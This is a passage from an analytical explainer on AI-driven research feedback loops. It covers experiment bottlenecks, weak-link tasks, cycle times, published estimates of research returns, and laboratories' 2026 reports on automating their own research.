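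When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of experimental chips puts a ceiling on research effort, and neither family of models produces an explosion. Better software keeps adding researchers, but the additional ones soon have almost no effect. Growth then behaves as it would with a constant human workforce, so the models differ in the same way as in the textbook case. With φ = 1, growth rises once and then stays steady. For σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, it could rise from 69 percent a year to at most 98 percent. With φ = 0.5, growth would slow down. Even if research effort jumped to its ceiling and raised growth to 98 percent, that rate would halve in about two years.

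Growth would still explode only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because growth would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers and no AI. Klüppel and Knott's estimates of φ are among the few above 1.

The ceiling rises if companies keep buying chips. In the semi-endogenous model, software then grows r times as fast as the supply of chips. If that supply doubles every ten months and r = 0.7, software efficiency doubles about every 14 months, compared with 4.3 months when experiments are not a bottleneck. With φ = 1, growth would keep accelerating, but only as long as companies kept buying chips.

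#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. When researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses 2^σ times as much computing power per researcher. If σ = 0.5, the multiple is about 1.4, and a larger share of the budget goes to researchers. If σ = 2, the multiple is four, and a larger share goes to computing power.

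The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and computing power easy to substitute for each other. The second is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

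The estimates differ because they measure experiments differently. The first counts raw computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect with σ above 1. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the share of research budgets spent on experiments rose too, as one would expect with σ below 1.

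Each estimate has a serious weakness. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changes the first estimate, which should not happen if raw computing power is the right measure. The second depends on a guess about how much computing power goes to research. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for this, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

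The staff figures also include people who do no research. With four companies and so few years, the data can't show whether σ is above or below 1, and whether a software explosion is possible at all depends on which it is.

#### A ceiling that moves

Forecasters need to know how far below 1 σ is, because a value only slightly below 1 would prevent an explosion only in a technical sense. At σ = 0.9, research effort could still rise 512-fold before reaching its ceiling, while at σ = 0.5 it could only double.

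AI researchers might also get more out of each chip by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second model. If a laboratory can predict how a full-sized model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Such a fixed advantage raises the ceiling once but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion.

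But AI researchers might keep getting better at using the chips they have. Suppose each doubling of A let laboratories run 41 percent more useful experiments on the same chips (a factor of 2 to the power 0.5). By the same algebra as before, growth would explode in the semi-endogenous model if r were above 2. In the fully endogenous model, where φ = 1, any steady improvement of this kind, however small, would make growth explode. The two families therefore differ again as soon as the limit on experiments starts to rise.

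This is probably the best answer to the bottleneck argument, but nobody has shown that experiments can keep shrinking. Whitfill and Wu mention that an algorithm that suits a model of GPT-2's size might be a bad choice for GPT-4. In that case, there is a limit to what researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could become bottlenecks, including data and the computing power for training. They cite an argument by Ho and others that most progress in algorithms has made better use of existing data, which would ease a data shortage. They point out that the strength of a feedback loop can change over time, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may run into a bottleneck later.

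### Tasks that people still do

People can also be the scarce input if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues found. Every task is then a "weak link" that limits overall output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

Automation does help the remaining people, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. If people alone can do a share h of the tasks, and AI labour on the rest is unlimited, research effort can rise to at most

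1 / h^(1/(1−σ))

times what the same people could do without AI. The table gives this maximum for different values of σ.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 2,200 times |
| 99% | 720 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times |

For a fixed h, the consequences in each family are the same as with a fixed stock of experimental chips.

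#### How slow the weak links could make it

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this framework to study US growth since 1950 and simulate the coming decades. They set σ at 0.3. Most studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital find values below 1, and an average across many of them is 0.3. Two recent studies give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard all these estimates as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of businesses automating more tasks.

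They also cite the history of computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the remaining tasks. A business automates a task when machines and people cost about the same, so almost all of the gain comes later, as the machines improve. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines and people had still improved as they did, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks still done by people, the weak links,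 would have limited the gains from better machines.

In their simulations, automation continues, including in research. New ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates the way the computer industry did. Productivity in that industry grew by nearly 13 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. Income in this simulation becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links.

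These figures are preliminary and rest on an estimate from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used because no statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. They call this a "heroic measurement". The future pace of automation is just as hard to know. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen much earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in their fastest scenario.

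#### A human share that keeps shrinking

The weak-link ceiling is fixed only if h is fixed. The ceiling rises each time AI becomes able to do another task, and if h keeps shrinking, it can keep rising forever, even though people always have some tasks left to do.

Jones and Liu (2022) show this for the economy as a whole in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*. In their model, people never become more productive at any given task. Machines take over more tasks and get better at the ones they already do. When these two kinds of progress stay in balance, income per person grows at a steady rate equal to the rate at which h shrinks divided by 1−σ. With σ = 0.5, for example, a human share that shrinks by 1 percent a year gives growth of 2 percent a year.

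Tadepalli applies the idea to AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. Progress in AI now has two effects. A 1 percent rise in A increases the research labour from each chip by η percent, which he calls efficiency, and it reduces h by κ percent, which he calls capability. (His own letter for κ is μ.) An explosion requires both

λη > 1−φ

and

λκ > (1−σ)(1−φ)

Dividing by 1−φ turns these conditions into rη > 1 for efficiency and rκ/(1−σ) > 1 for capability. If η = 1, as it is when L = C·A, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition is new, and with r = 1.2 and σ = 0.5 it requires κ to be above 0.42. Each doubling of A must then let AI take over at least a quarter of the tasks that people still do, or at least a third if σ = 0.3.

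Progress on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. The table illustrates this for a laboratory with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5. It measures research effort as the number of people needed to do the same work without AI.

| AI labour equal to | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 people | 396 | 5,300 | 9,100 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

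In the 50 percent column, a tenfold rise in AI labour adds only a tenth to research effort, because the tasks left to humans are weak links that limit the total. Making AI more efficient therefore helps little if it can't also do more of the tasks. In the first row, going from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because the laboratory still has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers and only spreads their labour across more tasks. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the research workforce stays the same size, and growth slows because ideas get harder to find.

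In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of progress, efficiency and capability, determines the outcome. Tadepalli's calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

His model assumes that φ is below 1. As φ approaches 1, the right-hand side of both conditions goes to zero, so any steady progress in efficiency and capability is enough for an explosion. Automation therefore has to reach a minimum speed in a semi-endogenous model, but only has to continue in a fully endogenous one. If automation stops completely, neither model produces an explosion.

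Slow automation can still delay the explosion by years when φ = 1. Suppose λ = σ = 0.5, software initially improves by 69 percent a year, and the human tasks are already the bottleneck. If each doubling of A lets AI take over only 7 percent of the remaining human tasks, the singularity is about 14 years away instead of 35 months.

In both Tadepalli's reply and the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, the human share keeps shrinking as technology improves, and an explosion is possible if it shrinks fast enough. The two differ mainly in how fast it shrinks, which also determines whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion in the network model by Davidson and colleagues.

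The reply's weakest assumption is that h always falls in the same proportion. The first half of research tasks may be much easier to automate than the last few. If people always had to do 1 percent of research tasks, perhaps because a law required human approval, the ceiling would return. It would be 10,000 times the original research effort at σ = 0.5, which leaves room for an enormous acceleration, but only 720 times at σ = 0.3.

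Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments. He shows how AI could overcome a shortage of human labour, but a laboratory could still lack the chips to test its ideas.

### The time each cycle takes

The remaining limit is time, which would apply even if AI could do every task and had all the chips it needed. The equations so far are continuous, so in them a software improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to develop the improvement and build it into a new system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time".

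If no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, there can't be a singularity. A laboratory completes only a finite number of cycles before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. This holds for every value of φ and λ.

#### How fast growth can still be

Growth can still be extremely fast. In continuous time, a fully endogenous loop with λ = 1 and software that starts out improving at 69 percent a year reaches a singularity after 17 months. In a variant of this example, improvements take effect only at the end of each three-month cycle.

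| Months since automation | A, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 5 |
| 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 2,800 |
| 36 | More than 300 billion |

There is no singularity at 17 months. Growth becomes double-exponential, and within another year and a half technology has passed any level that the model could plausibly describe. If cycles lasted a year instead of three months, A would be about 130 times its starting level after four years and 12,000 times after five. The length of a cycle therefore has a large effect on the forecast, even though no fixed length allows a singularity.

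Ord shows that with cycles of fixed length, growth can be faster than double-exponential. If each cycle added e^A to the technology level A, technology would grow as a tower of exponentials, gaining one level per cycle, but it would still be finite on every date.

A minimum cycle time doesn't change the condition for acceleration. In a semi-endogenous model with L = C·A, growth still speeds up from one cycle to the next if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Above that threshold, both families predict explosive growth, but the minimum cycle time rules out a singularity.

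#### Cycles that get shorter

A singularity becomes possible again if faster AI researchers keep shortening the cycle. For one to occur, the cycle lengths must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, and A must grow without limit as the number of cycles increases.

For example, if the first cycle takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, the total is 12 months. Even if A rises by just one unit per cycle, it is infinite by the end of the year. But if the cycles take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, their total grows without limit, and no amount of progress per cycle can produce a singularity, even if each cycle multiplies A by 2^A.

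The same two sequences appeared earlier as doubling times, but cycle times and doubling times can behave very differently. In the three-month example, A doubles in less and less time although the cycle never gets shorter. Ord therefore warns against taking falling doubling times as a sign of an approaching singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it. But those loops cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

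If cycles get shorter until they reach a minimum length, growth could accelerate and then hold at a steady exponential rate. Suppose that each cycle improves A by 10 percent and is 10 percent shorter than the last. The first takes six months, and none can take less than a week. Growth starts at about 21 percent a year and accelerates for almost five years. After that, A rises about 140-fold every year until it approaches some physical limit. Ord considers a path of this shape quite plausible.

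In the φ = 1 model, growth therefore keeps accelerating only if the percentage gain from each cycle keeps rising. It does when L = C·A, because each cycle starts with more researchers than the last. A cap on the percentage gain per cycle would return growth to a steady rate. Forecasters could then use the date 1/(λg0) to estimate roughly when the simple model must have stopped working, but they could infer little from it about how fast technology would be growing by then.

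#### Explosive growth without a singularity

Even in continuous time, the φ = 1 prediction of a singularity depends on the shape of the equation. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to the logarithm of A, so A grows double-exponentially. The equation fails Ord's test for a singularity because A would take infinitely long to reach infinity.

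Ord suggests that this equation could arise if A measures the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A. The technologist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason, and because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world.

In the terms used here, φ is 1, but each doubling of the workforce adds a fixed number of percentage points to growth instead of multiplying growth by 2^λ. The next table compares the two rules, starting from growth of 10 percent a year. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of A adds 10 percentage points.

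| Doublings of A so far | Growth with the logarithmic rule | Growth with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 110% | 320% |
| 20 | 210% | 10,240% |

The path without a singularity is ahead for the first five doublings. An economist with data on only a few doublings could easily misjudge which path is more explosive. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation.

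The logarithmic form needs conditions almost as exact as φ = 1. If φ is slightly below 1 and the rest of the equation stays the same, the rising difficulty of research eventually outweighs the logarithm and growth slows. If the logarithm is raised to a power slightly above 1, the singularity returns. Ord accepts that explosive growth without a singularity would be little more than a curiosity in continuous time, but he argues that cycle times make it the normal case.

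#### What the time limit leaves open

The obvious objection is that Ord rules out an outcome nobody expected. In the three-month example, the model without a singularity reaches extreme levels of technology only months after the model with one. Ord accepts that his classification of growth paths may matter less when growth can't continue forever.

He also says that the absence of a singularity would not make AI research safe or manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

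## Measuring the returns to AI research

In a semi-endogenous model, a software feedback loop accelerates only if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, is above 1. Davidson calls the value of r a "crucial empirical question". Economists had already asked the same question about older technologies.

The standard reference is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with the growth it produced in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in the US economy as a whole. In each case, it took more and more research to sustain the same percentage growth. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

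This decline took place over four decades. Chip density doubled about every two years, a continuous rate of 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5. In the economy as a whole, technology has grown only about a third as fast as research effort, which gives the standard r of 1/3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r for chips is fifteen times r for the whole economy. Forecasters can therefore infer little from the fact that AI research is getting harder unless they know how fast.

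### Dividing one growth rate by another

The same method works for AI. Tadepalli divides the growth of software efficiency, 92 percent a year, by the 86 percent growth of research staff, both as continuous rates:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

On this estimate, doubling cumulative research makes AI software about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough for the loop to sustain itself.

The division is valid only while technology grows at a steady rate. It gives too low a value for r if progress is still speeding up, and too high a value if progress is slowing down.

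The error can be large. Suppose r is really 1, with λ = φ = 0.5, and a laboratory's staff and software have both been growing 20 percent a year. The laboratory then increases its staff growth to 86 percent a year. Three years later, its software is growing 45 percent a year and still accelerating, so dividing software growth by staff growth gives about 0.5, half the true value of r. Leading AI laboratories have hired at roughly this pace since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the same calculation may underestimate r for them too.

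The error can also go the other way. The methods survey *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds that dividing growth rates probably overstates the returns to research on computer chess by a substantial amount.

A more basic problem is that dividing software's growth rate by that of staff can't show whether growth is fully endogenous. If φ = 1, r is infinite, but the ratio of two growth rates is always finite. With Tadepalli's growth rates, the ratio this year would be 1.07 even if φ were 1. In that case the ratio would rise every year as the larger workforce accelerated progress, so only a series of ratios could reveal that φ was 1. An estimate from a single ratio therefore assumes the semi-endogenous model and provides no evidence for it.

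### The published estimates

Most estimates of r for software come from a small group of researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency doubles in several fields with the growth of research inputs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses evidence from computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models and for vision. The table uses the figures Tadepalli collected for comparison and Erdil and colleagues' intervals for four more fields.

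| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs) | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | – | 0.25–3.10 |
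| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1. The ranges for SAT solvers and language models lie entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The estimates are not independent, so they are weaker evidence for an r above 1 than the same number of independent estimates would be. Anson Ho and Tom Davidson each worked on two of the studies, and computer vision appears three times. The average of about 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used also comes from published estimates of this kind.

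The ranges also measure different things. Erdil and colleagues give 90 percent intervals for the last four of their fields. For chess they report only a standard error, from which Tadepalli calculated a 95 percent interval. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of plausible values, from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed that equal ratios within it were equally likely. A value between 0.4 and 1.2 was therefore as likely as one between 1.2 and 3.6, which makes 1.2 their central estimate.

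Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is the lowest in the table. It is also one of the few fields with a test of whether research effort affects progress at all. Erdil and colleagues find a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004) but consider it weak evidence because they could not correct for other explanations, such as rapid progress attracting more research.

The other difficulty is measuring research effort. A count of papers on computer vision misses ideas that came from other fields, and a count of a laboratory's staff misses the university research and competitors' publications that the laboratory learns from. If this outside research grew more slowly than the laboratory's own staff, total research effort grew more slowly than the staff count implies, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

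### What is inside an estimate of 1.07

Tadepalli's calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice of data. His figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four measures. The last column of the table shows each measure divided by the same growth in staff.

| What the measure tracks | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
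| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| The same, counting only improvements that help at every scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |

The first measure gets half the weight because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. However, this measure is based on the prices of a few openly available models over about a year and a half. The other three cover roughly a decade, but they measure the cost of training. Without the third measure, the weighted average would give an r of 1.26.

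The third measure is so low because of a 2025 finding by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They attributed a factor of 2,700 in the nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Improvements that help equally at every size account for a factor of only 2.6.

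A software explosion is supposed to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. In that case, an r of 1.07 estimated while compute was growing rapidly would be far too high for a period when it was fixed.

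However, researchers may have found improvements for large training runs because laboratories were planning such runs, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues also raise. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for improvements that work at the current scale, but nobody knows how many they would find. The historical record can't settle this because training compute grew throughout.

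The denominator, the growth rate of research effort, is also uncertain. Tadepalli puts it at 86 percent a year, or 115 percent if research effort includes computing power for experiments, which lowers r to 0.8. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. If the whole sector contributes to the efficiency gains, that figure is the better denominator, and r is about 4.4.

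The periods don't match either. The growth in staff mostly dates from after late 2022, but the prices are from April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges this problem and describes each piece of his data as weak on its own.

#### The simulation

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how these uncertainties combine, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. An explosion requires the returns on efficiency and capability to both exceed 1, and his central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

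| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which describes past AI development. The simulations also exclude the fully endogenous case, because his model assumes that φ is below 1.

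He considers the sources of the uncertainty a more useful result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli derives it from the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task they complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. To estimate the share of all research that AI automates, he assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the work people still do.

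That 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. If he includes tasks of one hour or more, each doubling automates about 30 percent, and the same formula gives a return on capability of about 1.4 instead of 3.45. In both cases, research projects that take months are far outside the range of the data.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

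Tadepalli's r describes what would happen in the long run if past trends continued. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI improves research enough today for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

In their model, the answer depends on the product of three numbers.

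1. The return to research, r. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments do too, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.
2. The effect of efficiency on capability. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, so this number is 6.5.
3. The effect of capability on research. This is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index.

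The product exceeds 1 if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity at that time were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That gives a loop gain of about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1, which would have required roughly a twelvefold productivity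 gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Engineers reported it themselves, and because their work is only part of research, total research output must have risen by less. The figure also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. On this evidence, the average effect over the period was probably below the threshold.

But the condition depends on the effect of the next point, not the average effect of the last 16. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. If it rose in a straight line from zero and produced the same fourfold gain, it would have reached 17 percent by the last point, slightly above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would have reached only about 9 percent. We therefore can't tell from the survey figure whether the loop is now self-sustaining.

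The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If research inputs still triple each year, the lowest estimate would raise the threshold from 15 to 42 percent per point. The highest would lower it to 7 percent, so an effect of 9 percent would exceed it.

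Laboratories' budgets offer another way to estimate the effect. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share that goes to running AI researchers should reflect how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more point on the index is as valuable as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. The loop would then sustain itself only if running AI took up about half of all research spending, using the 30 percent figure, or essentially all of it, using the 15 percent figure. No laboratory publishes this share. It was probably small in 2024, when most of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments.

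Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill have since called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They also say the effect of capability on research is the most uncertain part of the model.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, since both put r close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues find that current AI systems don't yet contribute enough to research for the loop to sustain itself, while Tadepalli asks whether it would once AI does most of the research. In the simple model with an r of 1.07, as calculated earlier, growth begins to accelerate only when AI supplies about 93 percent of research labour, so the loop can be too weak today and still become strong enough as AI's share rises.

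### A test of φ = 1 in AI research

Jones rejected the simplest fully endogenous model because the number of researchers had risen fivefold without raising growth. AI laboratories now allow a similar test over a shorter period. With φ = 1 and λ = 1, the rate of software progress should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 86 percent a year, or about 2.4-fold annually. That is a thirteenfold increase in three years, so software progress should have become thirteen times as fast.

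The following comparison is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. Up to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. Thirteen times that pace would mean a halving every 20 days, or an improvement of several hundred thousandfold a year. The highest of the recent estimates above, tenfold a year, is only 2.3 times the earlier pace. An estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all software improvements combined would put the pace at 1.3 times the earlier one.

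The table shows how much each model predicts progress should have sped up from its pre-2023 pace after three years of this hiring.

| φ | With λ = 1 | With λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.9 | 5.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.9 times |
| 0 | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |

Taken at face value, the estimates rule out φ = 1 with λ = 1, but not φ = 1 with a smaller λ. If φ = 1, a λ of 0.33 would produce a 2.3-fold acceleration, and a λ of 0.09 would produce a 1.3-fold one. The estimates also can't distinguish these cases from a semi-endogenous model, since φ = 0.9 with λ = 0.5 also gives a 2.3-fold acceleration. Economists would need to measure λ separately to tell the two types of model apart.

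Even a small λ allows a rapid explosion. With φ = 1, λ = 0.33 and software already improving tenfold a year, the simple software loop reaches its singularity about 16 months after full automation. With λ = 0.09 and software improving 3.5-fold a year, it takes nearly nine years. So if φ = 1 passes a test only with a low λ, the result can still be consistent with alarming forecasts.

There are also several reasons to doubt the test itself. The most serious is that the count of researchers may be wrong. Whitfill and Wu point out that figures for laboratory staff include people in operations and product teams. If most of the new employees sell or run products, research staff grew more slowly than the total. The figures also leave out everyone who contributes from outside the laboratories. With the 23 percent growth of research and engineering staff across the sector, the simplest fully endogenous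 model (φ = 1 and λ = 1) predicts that progress should have become only 1.9 times as fast. That is within the range of the estimates, so the model passes the test on this measure.

A shortage of computing power could also reconcile φ = 1 with the evidence. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the main training run, laboratories may not be able to run more of them than before. That could then have kept research effort from growing, in which case even a fully endogenous model would predict little acceleration. If small experiments are good enough, the extra chips made research effort grow faster than staff, which makes the puzzle worse.

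The rates of progress before and after 2023 also measure different things. The earlier figure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while the tenfold figure covers all software improvements. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from counting more kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention one measure that is consistent throughout, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model. It fell 700-fold by 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year, with no sign of a thirteenfold acceleration. However, this measure tracks progress on a very small model, where later innovations help least.

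Finally, a second-wave model would predict no acceleration if the new staff had spread across new products. Testing this would require laboratories to report how many people work on each product. New products also replace old ones, which complicates the evidence as it does in the wider economy.

### What the laboratories report

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things.

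The fourfold gain in productivity comes from Anthropic's survey. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and both surveys relied on self-reports. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more ideas, particularly if AI writes longer programs or code for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

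A different test compared the decisions of AI systems and human researchers during research projects. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This test comes closer to measuring research ability, but it doesn't show how much AI would speed up a project.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. They caution that this measures activity, not research labour or r. OpenAI notes that more computing power contributed to the increase and that people still direct the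 work.

Anthropic's automation index is the most systematic measure of how far AI research has been automated. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the overall shares.

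The index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If Claude could do only the work it leads, the share left to people would have fallen from 99 to 74 percent in six months, a continuous rate of 58 percent a year. If 46 percent of that decline came from software, as Tadepalli estimates for time horizons, software alone reduced the human share by about 27 percent a year. That is below both the roughly 34 percent his condition for an explosion requires and his own estimate of 116 percent.

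The comparison is crude because Claude may be able to do many tasks that people still choose to lead, and because companies take time to reorganise their work. But it suggests that capability could be a tighter constraint than the return of 3.45 implies.

These figures also affect the test of φ = 1. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by 2026, research effort would have grown about fiftyfold since late 2022 instead of thirteenfold, and the missing acceleration would be even harder to explain. Either most of the reported gain doesn't reach the research that improves efficiency, or the returns to extra effort are low, and both would weaken the feedback loop.

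### What better evidence would look like

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would improve that data most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, but a laboratory could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

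Experiments of this kind could measure λ within months. They could not measure φ directly, because φ describes how research gets harder as technology advances, and all the teams would start from the same technology. But a good estimate of λ would make the staff-growth test much more informative. If λ were 0.5, φ = 1 would imply a 3.6-fold acceleration, compared with 0.9-fold for φ = 0.5. Laboratories with consistent records of staff and efficiency could distinguish between these two values of φ.

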